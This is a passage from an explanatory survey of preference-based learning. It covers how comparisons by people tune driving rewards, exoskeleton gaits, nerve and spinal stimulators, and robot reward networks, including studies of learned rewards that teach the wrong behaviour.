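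Katz and colleagues also had to choose the network's inputs. One driver's learned feature initially scored being ahead of the other car the same as being behind it, because the network received only the distance between them. After the researchers added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the feature scored being ahead higher, though the input's effect varied between drivers. Replacing the whole list of features with a network would leave fewer such choices, but the researchers thought it might need too much data to avoid overfitting.

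### Answers with more than one bit

Getting more information from each answer can also reduce the number of questions. The simplest way is to add an "About equal" option. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations of easy questions, this option led to fewer wrong answers, and volume removal no longer favoured identical trajectories.

Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, gave people a slider to show how much better one trajectory was than another. If someone just chooses the wide pass of the cyclist, the learner can conclude only that clearance has more than two-thirds of the weight of progress. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, explains that if people made no errors, any slider position short of the end would give an exact equation for the weights. Wilde and colleagues found that the slider helped in simulations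 and in two user studies. It brings back some of the difficulty of giving numbers, though people only have to judge the difference between two trajectories in front of them.

People can also give reasons for their choices. In an experiment on driving style, researchers added questions about which features had influenced a person's choice, and the system learned faster than it did from comparisons alone. In the cyclist example, the answer "because of the gap" would show that clearance mattered, while without a reason the choice could also reflect a dislike of speed.

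To learn preferences that depend on the situation, one team in 2026 designed comparisons that separate what a person generally wants from how much a feature matters in a particular context. Someone may always want a robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, but care much more when the cup is full. In simulations, the method needed a tenth as many comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. Twelve people then taught a system their own context-dependent preferences in person. The method could handle the case of the adult and the child on bicycles, provided that the system can tell them apart.

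*QuickLAP* (2025) combines spoken or written language with physical corrections instead of using comparisons. A passenger who steers the car away from a parked van may want more room around vans or may dislike driving near the kerb. If they add "watch out for the doors", a language model estimates which features the remark concerns and how their weights should change, and assigns a confidence to that interpretation. The algorithm combines these estimates with the evidence from the steering and updates the reward immediately. If either the remark or the correction is ambiguous, the other helps to interpret it.

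Fifteen people tested the system in a driving task and found it easier to understand and more collaborative than the alternatives. They also preferred the way it drove. Participants were correcting the car as it drove, so the study doesn't show whether language would improve comparisons by a similar amount. The language model also assigns each remark to features already in the reward. If the distance to a van's doors isn't among them, the passenger's warning can only change the weight of something else.

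## Exoskeletons and nerve stimulators tuned by their users' comparisons

Someone who wears a powered exoskeleton feels every setting they judge, unlike the volunteers who compared simulated cars without riding in them. Researchers can check the setting that the algorithm recommends by having the same person try it.

Learning is also simpler here than in most of the earlier examples, because the algorithm chooses a setting, such as the length of a step, and keeps it for the whole trial. Each setting is a complete policy, so the algorithm doesn't have to work out which moment of a trajectory led to the preference. Theorists call this a *dueling bandit* problem, after a gambler who plays two slot machines ("one-armed bandits") at a time and learns only which one paid more.

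### Comfort and relief without a sensor

Atalante, made by Wandercraft, is an exoskeleton with 12 motorised joints that lets people who can't move their legs walk. Its sensors record joint angles and the forces under the feet, but engineers don't know how these relate to comfort. Energy use, the usual measure for exoskeletons, doesn't help because the machine does the walking. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues, 2019), participants wore a mask that measured their energy use, and the readings showed no relation to which gaits they preferred.

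Engineers often tune lighter exoskeletons, which help people who can already walk, to reduce the energy the wearer uses. Measuring that energy requires the wearer to walk in a mask for several minutes at each setting. The wearer may not notice the reduction. In the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, the engineer Elliott Rouse explains that people are very insensitive to changes in their own metabolic rate.

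The patient may be the only source of information for tuning a nerve stimulator. *Personalizing Dual-Target Cortical Stimulation with Bayesian Parameter Optimization* describes a woman with pain after a stroke, whose doctors had placed electrodes over two areas of her brain. Her relief varied greatly with the settings, some of which caused twitching, numbness or difficulty speaking. She rated her pain between 5 and 8 out of 10 during one day of tests, but a pain score doesn't show how much difficulty speaking she would accept for one point less pain.

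### One round with three settings

Tucker and colleagues' algorithm, CoSpar, treats each combination of settings as a point in a space, which is a line if there is one setting and a plane if there are two. It uses a Gaussian process, the smooth-curve model that Bıyık and colleagues used for rewards, to estimate, with an error bar, how much the user likes each combination. It assumes that people like similar combinations about equally, so each trial also provides information about nearby ones.

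The chance that the user prefers A to B is

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((f(A) − f(B)) / s)

where f is the user's hidden liking for a setting and s is the amount of noise in the answers. As in the questionnaire method for patients, Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. It gives an S-shaped curve much like Bradley–Terry's.

Suppose there are three step lengths: 10, 13 and 16 cm. Before any trial, the algorithm guesses a liking of 0 for each, with an error bar of 1. The correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring lengths and 0.06 between the shortest and the longest, and s is 0.5. The user walks with 10 cm, then with 13 cm, and prefers 13. The next round goes like this:

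1. The algorithm draws one random curve from all those that its guess allows, giving more plausible curves a higher chance.
2. It finds the highest point on that curve, here 16 cm, and the user walks with that setting.
3. The user reports whether this trial was better or worse than the last one, and again prefers 13 cm.
4. The algorithm updates its guess.

| | 10 cm | 13 cm | 16 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
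| Guess after the first comparison | −0.36 ± 0.93 | 0.36 ± 0.93 | 0.31 ± 0.95 |
| Random curve | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Guess after the second comparison | −0.04 ± 0.88 | 0.69 ± 0.87 | −0.04 ± 0.88 |

After the first comparison, 16 cm had an estimated score nearly as high as that of the winner, 13 cm, because the two settings are adjacent. An algorithm that always chose the setting with the highest estimate would have stayed with 13 cm and never tested 16 cm. Thompson sampling draws a random curve instead, so it sometimes tests uncertain settings. As the error bars shrink, the draws settle on the user's favourites, and the user spends less time in gaits they dislike.

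The user can also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. CoSpar records the suggestion as a comparison in which the user preferred the new gait, although they haven't tried it yet.

### Walking in Atalante

Three able-bodied people tested the CoSpar algorithm in the Atalante exoskeleton, with 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 cm. They compared each gait only with the one before, because people found it hard to remember more than two. After 20 trials, each person walked with the gaits that the algorithm rated best, middling and worst, in random order, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the algorithm's, which would happen by chance once in 216 attempts. One of the three then tuned two settings at once, starting with step length and duration and then moving to step length and width, and those rankings matched too.

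CoSpar quickly becomes too slow as the number of settings grows, because it updates its estimate for every combination after each trial. Six settings with ten values each make a million combinations. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) solved this with LineCoSpar, described in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*. In each round, LineCoSpar draws a line in a random direction through the current favourite and considers only the points on that line and the gaits already tried.

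Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each completed 30 trials in about an hour of testing. They could adjust step length, duration, width and height, as well as pelvic roll and tilt. The researchers then had each person compare the gait the algorithm had selected with random gaits four times, without announcing that the test had begun. The volunteers preferred the selected gait in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four people preferred it all four times, one preferred it three times and one only once.

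Comparison with random gaits is a weak test. If people always answered correctly, a gait better than 83% of the alternatives would win about 20 times in 24, but out of a million combinations, 170,000 would still be better. The test shows that LineCoSpar found gaits people liked, but not that it found their favourites. Users' suggestions also contributed to the results, so they weren't due to comparisons alone.

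Tucker and colleagues also tested whether two formulas could have predicted users' preferences. One favoured dynamic walking, in which the body tips into each step, and the other favoured keeping the body's weight over the feet. The first predicted every preference of two users but only one in eight of a third user's. The second predicted all of the third user's preferences and between 38% and 75% of everyone else's. There were few comparisons, but the results suggest that one written reward would have suited some users badly. A formula with weights set for each user might still have worked.

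### Mapping the gaits a user will accept

A therapist or designer may want to know which gaits a person can tolerate as well as which one they like best. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) therefore estimates how much the user likes each gait, except those the user would never want to repeat. After each trial, the user labels the gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good" and can also compare it with the previous one. A label carries up to two bits of information, twice as much as a comparison, and helps show where the region of unacceptable gaits begins.

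The algorithm avoids a gait once a fairly optimistic guess (the estimate plus 0.45 times its error bar) falls in the "very bad" range. Users therefore still experience some unpleasant gaits, which Li and colleagues accept because the gaits are uncomfortable rather than catastrophic. From the remaining gaits, the algorithm chooses the trial with the highest information gain, the criterion that also made questions about driving easier to answer.

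Three non-disabled people each tried 30 gaits, out of 1,750 combinations of four settings, and then 10 more to test the predictions. Most predicted labels were within one category of the person's own. That is a lenient standard, because predicting "neutral" every time would fail only when the user answered "very bad". The maps showed that all three people strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvic roll and tilt but disagreed about step length and duration, a pattern that a search for one favourite gait would have missed.

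Li and colleagues found the labels noisy. They had expected labels to be less reliable than comparisons, because users must remember every earlier gait to label consistently, but they did not measure the two kinds of noise separately. So the study doesn't establish that comparisons are more reliable than labels for people in an exoskeleton.

### Ankle and hip exoskeletons

Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, tested whether people have a stable preference at all. Participants wearing ankle exoskeletons used a touchscreen grid to adjust the strength and timing of the push, without seeing the values. They reliably returned to the settings they preferred. According to the University of Michigan, people needed a couple of hours to discover what they liked, and could then find it again within a couple of minutes.

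*User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) used the data from that experiment to shorten the search. A neural network trained on the earlier users' preferences ranked candidate combinations of settings, and each new wearer chose between pairs of promising ones. The method tuned four settings in at most 50 choices. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tuned six settings of a hip exoskeleton in 20 comparisons without earlier users' data. Its algorithm, which also uses a Gaussian process, draws most of its candidates from the region of settings the user seems to like.

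| | People | Settings | Trials or choices | Favourite beat a random setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atalante with LineCoSpar | 6 | 6 | 30 | 83% |
| Ankle exoskeleton | 13 | 4 | Up to 50 | 88% |
| Hip exoskeleton | 5 | 6 | 20 | 91% |

The percentages don't show which algorithm is best, because the devices and the ranges of random settings differed. Liu and colleagues also found that users chose the favourite less often when the random setting resembled it. This could mean that the algorithm came close to the best setting without finding it, or that people can't feel small differences.

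Tuning went worse for a prosthesis user in *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, who tried each setting for 23 seconds and judged whether it was better or worse than the previous one. The user later compared the final setting with a generic one and the one the search had started from, and ranked the starting setting first. One person's results can't show how often this happens, but comparing the final setting only with random ones would probably have missed the problem. The starting setting is a useful comparison because the user could have kept it without any tuning.

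### Whether preferred settings save energy

In Liu and colleagues' study, the tuned hip exoskeleton cut energy use by about 15% compared with unassisted walking. Only two or three people took part in those validation trials, and they did not try the exoskeleton on a standard setting, so the personal tuning may account for little of the saving.

Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, provide better evidence on this point, although their participants adjusted the settings themselves instead of answering comparisons. Eleven healthy people used a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton and settled on a favourite setting in 11 minutes on average. With that setting, they used 16.6% less energy than when they wore the device without assistance. The researchers estimated the saving at 13.1%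 compared with not wearing it.

The researchers then moved each timing away from the person's favourite by up to 8% of a stride, and energy use did not change significantly. Yet the favourites differed between people by as much as 22.5% of a stride. Saving energy therefore can't fully explain people's choices. They may have been choosing comfort or a feeling of stability, or stopped searching once the assistance felt good enough.

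### Spinal cord stimulation

Electrodes implanted over the lower spinal cord can help some people with paralysed legs to stand. Sui, Yue and Burdick (2017), in *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces*, tuned such implants for two patients. The 16 electrodes allowed about 43 million stimulation patterns, which clinical knowledge narrowed to between 1,000 and 10,000. Neither video nor recordings of muscle activity consistently measured how well a patient stood, so clinicians, rather than the patients who felt the stimulation, compared one pattern with another by watching the patient.

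With a few hundred comparisons and thousands of patterns, most patterns would never get a trial. Sui and colleagues' algorithm therefore shares each result among patterns with similar electric fields. Suppose pattern A beats pattern B, and the correlation between their fields is 0.5. An untested pattern C has a correlation of 0.8 with A and 0.4 with B. The algorithm credits C with

(0.8 + 0.4) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.8 of a comparison

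and, because C resembles the winner more than the loser, with

0.8 × log 0.4 / (log 0.8 + log 0.4) = 0.64 of a win

As results accumulate, the algorithm discards patterns that are clearly worse than the best one so far. After 414 comparisons across the two patients, it had found a group of good patterns for each. For one patient, this group included all the patterns that clinicians had picked by hand, plus others that worked well. Sui and colleagues conclude that the algorithm did no worse than specialised physicians. Clinicians also judged how well the patients stood, so the result shows that the algorithm could search efficiently for patterns that clinicians considered good, but not whether the patients would have agreed.

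*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) reports a similar experiment on grip in a patient with paralysis of all four limbs. A bad stimulation pattern can be painful and set back rehabilitation, so the algorithm gradually expanded the range of patterns it classified as safe. In 564 trials over ten weeks, it never tried an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials it clearly surpassed the physician's best choice. The physician had no comparable search of hundreds of new patterns to draw on, and with only one patient, it is unclear whether others would need as many trials.

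Some goals of stimulation are measurable. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) aimed to activate one muscle without activating others and used the score

response of the target muscle / (1 + total response of the other muscles)

If the target muscle's response is 0.8 and the other muscles' responses add up to 0.6, the score is 0.5. Each test took 0.8 seconds, while each of Sui and colleagues' standing trials took about five minutes. Comparisons are slower than sensor readings when a sensor can measure the goal, but activating one muscle selectively is a narrower goal than standing well.

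Patients made the comparisons in the E-STAND study. As *Epidural stimulation restores muscle synergies by modulating neural drives* describes, researchers first chose the electrodes from movement and muscle signals. The participants then took home 15 combinations of pulse frequency and width, used one each day, and reported every evening whether they preferred it to the previous day's. A machine learning model turned the answers into a map of preferences. Over a day, participants can notice fatigue or discomfort that a short clinic test would miss, but a bad night's sleep could also change their answer.

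### Deep brain stimulation and pain relief

Doctors can measure symptoms of Parkinson's disease, so researchers can test whether patients prefer the stimulator setting with the best reading. In *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*, an algorithm searched for the stimulation frequency that most reduced muscle stiffness. Patients preferred a different frequency, possibly because stronger suppression brought side effects that the stiffness score didn't include.

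Gülke, Juárez Paz and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple input algorithm-guided Deep Brain stimulation-programming for Parkinson's disease patients*, addressed several symptoms at once with a weighted combination of sensor readings and clinicians' scores. Patients' preferences can also reflect burdens other than symptoms. *Pulse Dosing of 10-kHz Paresthesia-Independent Spinal Cord Stimulation Provides the Same Efficacy* found that when people with spinal stimulators for chronic pain chose between programs, pain relief mattered about twice as much to them as the burden of recharging.

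When there are only a few settings, patients can also compare them without a learning algorithm. In *Efficacy and safety of single-trajectory posterior subthalamic area and subthalamic nucleus*, six people with tremor alternated at home between three programs, using each for at least a week. The programs stimulated one brain area, another, or both, and five of the six people chose the program that stimulated both.

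Waiting weeks between changes would make a larger search impractical. *In silico development and validation of Bayesian methods* (Nagrale, Yousefi and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in brain stimulation for mental illness, where doctors also rely on noisy self-reports. It proposes an objective measure of the brain's response that could test a setting in seconds or minutes, but researchers would still have to show that a better reading means the patient feels better.

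### Preferences that change

A person's favourite setting may change with practice. Schäfer and colleagues cite a study in which people's energy use kept falling until they had walked for about 109 minutes, spread over several days. The LineCoSpar volunteers finished after about an hour, and each tuning session in Liu and colleagues' study took about 20 minutes, so many participants were probably still learning to walk with the device when they chose. An algorithm that assumes a fixed preference may then average what a person liked as a beginner with what they liked after more practice.

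Preferences also depend on the activity. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) had six healthy people try 101 settings on an ankle exoskeleton at each of three walking speeds. As they walked faster, they tended to prefer a stronger and earlier push. Six people, including three from the ankle study, tested an elbow exoskeleton. Their preferences changed with the weight they lifted and how much they had exercised beforehand.

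Preferences at similar speeds were alike, so an algorithm could learn about one speed from answers given at another. When answers were shared across speeds, five trials per speed worked about as well as eight without sharing. Baek and colleagues calculated this from recorded answers and have not yet shown that it helps while someone is wearing the device. In their simulations, sharing made the results worse when preferences at neighbouring speeds had little in common. The recorded answers were also unusually consistent, because participants whose rating contradicted their comparison had to answer again until the two agreed.

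### Comfort, therapy and safety

These experiments test the claim for comparisons more directly than simulations or hospital records can. But nearly all the exoskeleton users were healthy, while Atalante is meant for people with paralysis, whose preferences Tucker and colleagues expect to differ. Many people with paralysed legs have also lost feeling in them, so they may not notice a gait that strains a knee or rubs the skin.

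Comfort can also conflict with treatment. Someone relearning to walk after a stroke may prefer a setting that does most of the work for them, although recovery may depend on doing more of it themselves. An algorithm that learns only from comfort would move towards that setting. A therapist could rule out settings that give too much help, or make some of the comparisons, but would then have to decide how to weigh progress against discomfort.

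In most of these studies, engineers or doctors decided in advance what the user could try. Atalante's gaits came from a library of stable walking patterns, Liu and colleagues restricted every setting to a range they considered safe, and the patients with tremor could adjust stimulation strength only within preset limits. Users can compare two settings only after trying both, so their comparisons can't prevent the first fall caused by an unsafe setting.

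## Robots trained with neural-network rewards and human comparisons

A robot learning to walk or to feed someone chooses the force at every joint many times a second, whereas an exoskeleton user tunes at most six settings. Few people could list every feature that separates a good attempt from a bad one. In the laboratory driving studies, researchers wrote four or five features and used comparisons to set the weights. A neural network can instead learn the reward from raw measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, or from video game pixels. Designers then write fewer formulas, but the network may reward something irrelevant that happened to accompany good behaviour.

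### A backflip and a car that keeps pace

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used a neural network as the reward function and ran the three parts of the learning loop at the same time. People compared video clips that lasted one or two seconds. They could pick either clip, call the two equally good or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories. With short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about 100 times as many comparisons using less than ten times as much human time.

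The program trained three reward networks on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which they disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the Bradley–Terry formula to

P(A ≻ B) = 0.9 × σ(R(A) − R(B)) + 0.05

where σ is the usual S-shaped curve. Suppose the returns of two clips differ by 10 and someone picks the worse one by accident. That answer adds 10.0 to the loss under the ordinary formula and 3.0 under this one, so a single slip distorts the reward much less.

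The first tests used tasks with a known score, which the researchers hid from the learner. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds to make each comparison. With 700 comparisons, the learner did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as it did when trained on the true score. In seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. The learner never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, it did better with human comparisons than with the true score, because contractors gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

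The researchers then taught behaviours that had no score, making the comparisons themselves. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could repeatedly do backflips and land upright. After about 1,300, the car in Enduro stayed level with other cars for much of the game instead of overtaking them, although changes in the scenery disrupted this behaviour. The researchers judged the results from videos, so these experiments show that the method can teach such behaviours, but not how often it succeeds.

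The researchers had to keep asking people for comparisons throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, a policy for the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

### Reusing old experience

The 2017 algorithm learned only from the policy's latest attempts, because older attempts had out-of-date scores from earlier versions of the reward. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept all the old attempts and recalculated their scores every time the reward network changed. If new comparisons show that raising a leg matters and twitching it doesn't, the algorithm can immediately learn from every leg movement the robot has made.

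PEBBLE also has the robot explore before anyone answers a question, because two clips of random flailing are hard to compare. During this stage, the reward for reaching a state is

log(distance to the k-th nearest state already visited)

The robot therefore tries unfamiliar positions, and the first clips that people see are more varied. On a simulated four-legged robot, PEBBLE needed 1,400 comparisons to match the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 comparisons.

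A program that knew the true reward answered those questions. For new behaviours, the researchers answered them themselves. They taught a backflip with 50 comparisons and a front-leg wave, on the four-legged robot, with 200. The drop from 900 comparisons to 50 for a backflip is impressive, but neither study measured how good the flips were. The researchers also found that a simulated walker could earn the maximum hand-written reward while using only one leg. They taught it to use both with 200 comparisons.

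### Trying out behaviour in a learned model

Practice on a real robot can be slow and dangerous, even if people answer few questions. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) first trained a network to predict how the robot's state changes after each action. Their algorithm uses this network to predict the outcomes of many action sequences, keeps the sequences with the highest predicted reward and generates similar ones. It then asks people to compare pairs of predicted trajectories that the robot has never carried out.

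In a simple maze, the new method and PEBBLE both learned from 60 comparisons and eventually reached the goal every time. PEBBLE needed 200 training runs, while the new method needed 30, or 18 if it started with two demonstrations. But the new method had already used 1,000 runs to learn how the maze responds to actions, and PEBBLE had used 150 to explore. For one user, the total without demonstrations was therefore 1,030 runs for the new method and 350 for PEBBLE.

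The advantage comes from reusing the prediction network for other people. If PEBBLE could reuse its exploration too, both methods would use a total of 1,150 runs for five users, and the new method would use fewer from the sixth user on. When the learner saw the maze only as an image, the new method reached the goal in 69% of tests with ten demonstrations and 25% without them, while PEBBLE never reached it. A program made all the comparisons in these experiments without errors, so the savings with human answers are unknown.

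### Simulating human mistakes

Most of these results depend on labellers that know the true reward and apply it perfectly. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark with six simulated labellers, five of which each depart from this ideal in one way. To see how they differ, suppose clip A has rewards of 3, 1 and 0 at its three moments, for a return of 4, and clip B has rewards of 0, 1 and 2.5, for a return of 3.5.

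| Labeller | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the higher return | A |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula | A 62% of the time |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | A 90% of the time |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both returns are below a threshold, here 5 | None |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the returns are within a threshold, here 1 | Tie |
| Myopic | Counts earlier moments less, here by 10% per step | B |

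The myopic labeller picks B because B's weighted total is 0 + 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4, while A's is 2.43 + 0.9 + 0 = 3.33.

PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method worked fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal labellers. They often performed poorly with the stochastic and mistake labellers, which give wrong answers. Training the network to be slightly less certain of every answer, a standard remedy, helped only a little. On the difficult four-legged task, skipping pairs or calling ties gave better results than always picking a winner. Similarly, treating unranked pairs as ties improved survival in the simulated cancer trials.

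The mistake labeller is as likely to be wrong about a collision as about a trivial difference, whereas the stochastic labeller's error rate depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward in the example were ten times as large, the stochastic labeller would pick A 99% of the time instead of 62%. People's errors may not follow either pattern, so good results with all six labellers would still be only indirect evidence about people.

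Christiano and colleagues compared human answers with simulated ones directly. Contractors' answers were between half as useful and just as useful as error-free simulated answers, depending on the robot task. On a four-legged robot, human answers did clearly better, apparently because the instructions included a preference for standing upright. In the Atari games, human feedback usually did about as well as simulated feedback or slightly worse. Simulated answers therefore didn't greatly overstate how well human feedback would work in those tests, but the contractors were answering simple questions about simple tasks. B-Pref allowed up to 20,000 comparisons for its robot-arm tasks, which would take a person about 22 hours at four seconds each.

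### Rewards that predict answers but teach the wrong behaviour

Even accurate comparisons can produce a bad reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons made by a program with access to the true reward. They tested the networks on new pairs and then used them to train simulated robot arms.

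| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Task success with learned reward | Task success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the robot sometimes moved the spoon behind the person's head. Almost all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so two different rewards fitted them equally well:

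| Position of the spoon | Reward for moving towards the back of the head | Reward for being close to the mouth |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind | +20 | −20 |

Both rewards rank the first three positions the same way. The network learned something like the first reward, and a policy that maximizes this learned reward moves straight past the mouth. New test pairs didn't reveal the error because they came from the same kinds of trajectories as the training pairs.

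In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Fast movement had been slightly more common in the good examples, so the network gave it a small positive weight. Reinforcement learning then produced speeds far beyond any in the examples, and at those speeds even a small weight produced a large reward. The fault was in the learned reward, which gave 45.0 points to the spinning policy and 3.4 to a policy that reached for the target.

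Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching, but leaving out a relevant one can be as damaging as including irrelevant ones. When the reward network received no information about the food, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without information about the food, so that information was necessary for learning the reward from comparisons, though not for the feeding itself.

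On the scratching task, performance rose sharply only when the researchers added a signal for whether the robot had completed a scratch. More comparisons and a larger network did not solve the problem. The added signal is a hand-written feature, which neural networks were supposed to replace.

Tien and colleagues also found that errors in the answers made policies much worse, even though predictions on new pairs remained accurate. In the driving experiments, Katz and colleagues used predictions on new comparisons to check a learned feature. That check is useful, but designers also need to train a policy and watch what it does.

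### Can more questions fix the problem?

One reply is that Tien and colleagues' main experiments used comparisons gathered before the robot started training. In a loop like the one from 2017, someone would soon see a clip of the spoon behind the head, and their answer would correct the reward. The endless rallies in Pong support this reply because they appeared when the researchers stopped asking for comparisons during training. Tien and colleagues agree that further questions may help, but they regard learning a reward from incomplete measurements as an open problem.

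Further questions also come too late if the robot has to do something dangerous before anyone can object. Liu and colleagues' algorithm partly solves this by showing people imagined trajectories that score well under the current reward, so a person could reject the misplaced spoon before a robot moved it. The prediction network would have to be accurate enough to show where the spoon would go.

Another possible remedy is to penalize a policy for straying from the examples. Tien and colleagues tried one such penalty, but performance got worse because the policy learned to exploit the network that calculated the penalty. Simpler penalties, such as the distance between a new path and the old policy's path, might still work.

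The problem also occurs without comparisons. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a game in which a coin is always at the right-hand end during training, so a learner can mistake running right for the goal of getting the coin. But in Tien and colleagues' experiments, training with the true reward succeeded at least 83% of the time, so most of the failures there came from the learned reward.

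### People choosing paths for a four-legged robot

*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with human comparisons and a real robot. The researchers started with recordings of robots that people had steered by remote control. Joystick errors and delays mean the recorded path isn't always the best one available. For each of 187,920 scenes, the researchers produced four possible paths: the original, two rotated versions and one that took account of which side an annotator thought the robot should favour.

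Eight annotators compared the safety and suitability of paths drawn on the same camera image. The four paths on each image form six pairs, which makes 1.13 million comparisons in all. At four seconds per comparison, going through them once would take about 1,250 hours, compared with five hours for the longest experiment in 2017. Two people annotated each scene and agreed 79% of the time.

The researchers used the answers in two ways. The first was to train navigation models to copy the path that won the most comparisons in each scene. The second was to fit a reward network with the Bradley–Terry formula and train the models to maximize

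R(path) − β × distance from the original model's path

where the distance is the average squared gap between matching points on the two paths, divided by two. The reward network predicted 83% of new comparisons correctly.

A Ghost Robotics Vision60, a four-legged robot, then had to reach a goal in three settings with pedestrians, glass walls or rows of desks. It had no separate system for avoiding obstacles. The researchers tested each version of three navigation models five times in each setting. The table shows how many times out of 15 the robot reached the goal with each version.

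| Navigation model | Trained on recorded paths | Trained on winning paths | Trained on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| ViNT | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| OmniVLA | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Total out of 45 | 9 (20%) | 22 (49%) | 25 (56%) |

Human judgements clearly helped, though most of the gain came from the simpler method of copying the winning path. The learned reward added three successes in 45 trials, too few to show that it is better at reaching the goal. Its advantage in safety was clearer. Collisions and emergency interventions fell from about one per run to one in every two runs when the robot copied winning paths, and to one in every five with the learned reward.

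The reward network was less accurate on new comparisons than Tien and colleagues' networks, yet it led to better behaviour than in the recordings. The task probably had fewer loopholes, because the network scored short paths and the penalty kept new paths near the old ones. The results came from one type of robot in three places.

### When some of the answers are wrong

Many recent robot arms use a diffusion policy, a network that starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a movement. These policies often learn several ways of doing a task from demonstrations, and a user may want only one. *RoDiF* adapts direct preference optimization to these policies by treating each refinement step as part of the decision. It also changes the training objective so that incorrect human comparisons affect the policy less.

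*RoDiF* allows for wrong answers by having designers supply γ, an upper estimate of the share of answers that are wrong. It accepts any policy that agrees with at least a share 1 − γ of all the answers. For example, if someone answers three comparisons and gets one wrong, the policy they want agrees with only two of the answers. A method that required agreement with all three would reject that policy, but *RoDiF* accepts it when γ is one third. The actual algorithm uses a smooth version of this count.

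The experiments used five simulated robot-arm tasks. The researchers sorted clips by whether they showed the desired behaviour, then paired every clip in one group with every clip in the other, so nobody compared the pairs individually. For the obstacle task, 20 clips of each kind gave 400 comparisons. The researchers reversed some of the comparisons at random to imitate human errors.

| Desired behaviour | Comparisons | How often before training | After training, all answers correct | After training, 30% reversed |
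|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass obstacles on the left | 400 | 20% | 88% | 84% |
| Push blocks in the chosen way | 900 | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| Sort the red block first | 2,500 | 23% | 38% | 33% |
| Push a box from the inside | 1,600 | 82% | 90% | 86% |
| Stack blocks in a chosen order | 2,015 | 26% | 52% | 41% |

The ordinary objective did about equally well when all the answers were correct, but its performance fell more as errors increased. The arm could show the desired behaviour and still fail at the task. Before training, it pushed the box from the correct side 82% of the time but got it into position only 5% of the time. Training raised the success rate to 12%.

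Random reversals are also an easy kind of error to handle. In the obstacle task, each good clip appeared in 20 comparisons and would still win about 14 of them if 30% were reversed. A person who misunderstood a clip would probably misjudge it every time. If 30% of users really preferred passing on the right, *RoDiF* would treat their preference as a mistake. For two of the tasks, the researchers set γ according to the error rate they had introduced, which a designer working with real users wouldn't know. For the other three, they used 0.45 throughout.

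### Asking people for their reasons

Christiano and colleagues asked contractors only which clip was better. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) also asked people to tick reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". They trained their network to predict both the choice and the reasons, which they hoped would make it focus on the relevant measurements. People answered 350 questions about a simulated off-road vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles.

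The researchers added the learned reward to a hand-written one, with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. They also tested penalizing the network for giving very large rewards or changing them abruptly from one moment to the next. With the hand-written reward alone, the vehicle succeeded 67.5% of the time.

| Training of the reward network | Success at weight 0.1 | Success at weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 67% | 65% |
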